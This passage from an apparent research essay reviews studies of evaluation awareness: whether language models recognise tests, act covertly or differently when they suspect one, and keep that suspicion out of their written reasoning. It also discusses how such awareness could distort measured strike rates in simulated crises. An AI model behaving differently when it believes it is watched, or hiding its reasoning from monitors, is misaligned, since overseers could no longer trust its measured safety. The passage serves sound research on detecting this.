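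These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it.

In ordinary tests, model outputs seldom mention testing, though the rate depends on the scenario. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), for 11 of 15 models, fewer than 5% of reasoning traces mentioned a test in every condition. Li and colleagues cite much higher rates from safety tests, including up to a third of the runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested for scheming.

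Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) identified internal activity associated with recognising a test, then strengthened or weakened it. This changed how the models responded to harmful requests, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. That paper also cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that adding or removing thoughts about tests changed how often models acted covertly, and Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

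A brief search found no study that measures test recognition in a conflict game. Most prisoner's dilemma prompts describe a game for points, so models have little to detect. Recognition matters more in simulations such as the one by Rivera and colleagues, which told models that their actions had real consequences. A model that didn't believe this might treat a nuclear strike as a move in a game.

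Recognising tests could distort a model's measured strike rate. Suppose a model recognises 80% of simulated crises as tests, and strikes in 30% of those and in 10% of the crises it takes to be real. Its measured strike rate is 26%. A second model that recognises tests equally often but has the two strike rates reversed would have a measured rate of 14%. The second model looks safer in the experiment but would strike three times as often as the first in a crisis it believed was real.

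Payne's prompts may have encouraged models to recognise the crisis as a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models stopped recognising tests in a set of safety scenarios when researchers removed instructions telling the models to reflect on their own thinking. Payne asks models to assess their own forecasting ability every turn, which few real tasks do. Researchers could easily test the effect of that request by removing it and keeping the crisis unchanged. After each decision, they could ask a separate copy of the model how likely the crisis was to be real, because asking the player before it moves would suggest to it that the crisis might not be.

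### What written reasoning can show

A model's written reasoning sometimes gives direct evidence of where a move came from. When Gemini worked backwards from round 10 in Chupilkin's attack-or-wait game, it applied a textbook argument that the rules might not support. Written reasoning can also show that a model misread the payoffs or thinks it is being tested. Payne and Alloui-Cros rely on passages in which models adjust to a particular opponent's moves. These passages are better evidence against recitation than strategic vocabulary, because the exact sequence of moves is unlikely to be in the training data. But a model could also adjust to its opponent by following a memorised rule such as tit-for-tat, so the passages don't rule out recitation.

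A model's failure to mention a test is much weaker evidence about whether it recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for signs of test recognition in the internal activity and written answers of six open models. A simple measure of internal activity separated tests from real conversations in every model, with scores above 0.7. Yet the model that most often showed awareness in writing did so in only 6.1% of its answers, and the internal measure barely predicted which ones.

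The internal measure may be detecting a prompt's format rather than the model's recognition of a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that such measures respond mostly to the standard layout of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues compared benchmark questions with messages from real users, which differ in format as well as purpose. Part of the gap between what the models seemed to recognise and what they wrote could therefore be measurement error.

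Other evidence suggests that models can act on a suspicion without writing it down. Researchers trained a model to add a specific kind of note to its code only when it takes the task to be a test, then looked for cases where it added the notes without mentioning a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos similarly acting as if it had recognised a test, with no sign of this in its reasoning.

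Asking for reasoning can also change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. When Bin Tareaf told Qwen3-8B to think step by step before choosing, its cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 99 percentage points. The written steps may show how the model decides when it is told to reason first, but they can't explain why it cooperated without that instruction.

Researchers can learn more by editing a model's reasoning than by reading it. They could remove a sentence in which the model names the prisoner's dilemma or suspects a test, let it continue from there, and compare its strike rate with runs where they removed an unrelated sentence. A difference would show that the sentence affected the model's moves. If there were no difference, recognition could still have mattered, because the model may have recognised the game before it wrote anything. With an open model, researchers can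 also examine its internal activity. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) sets up such a study using a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a fixed opponent.
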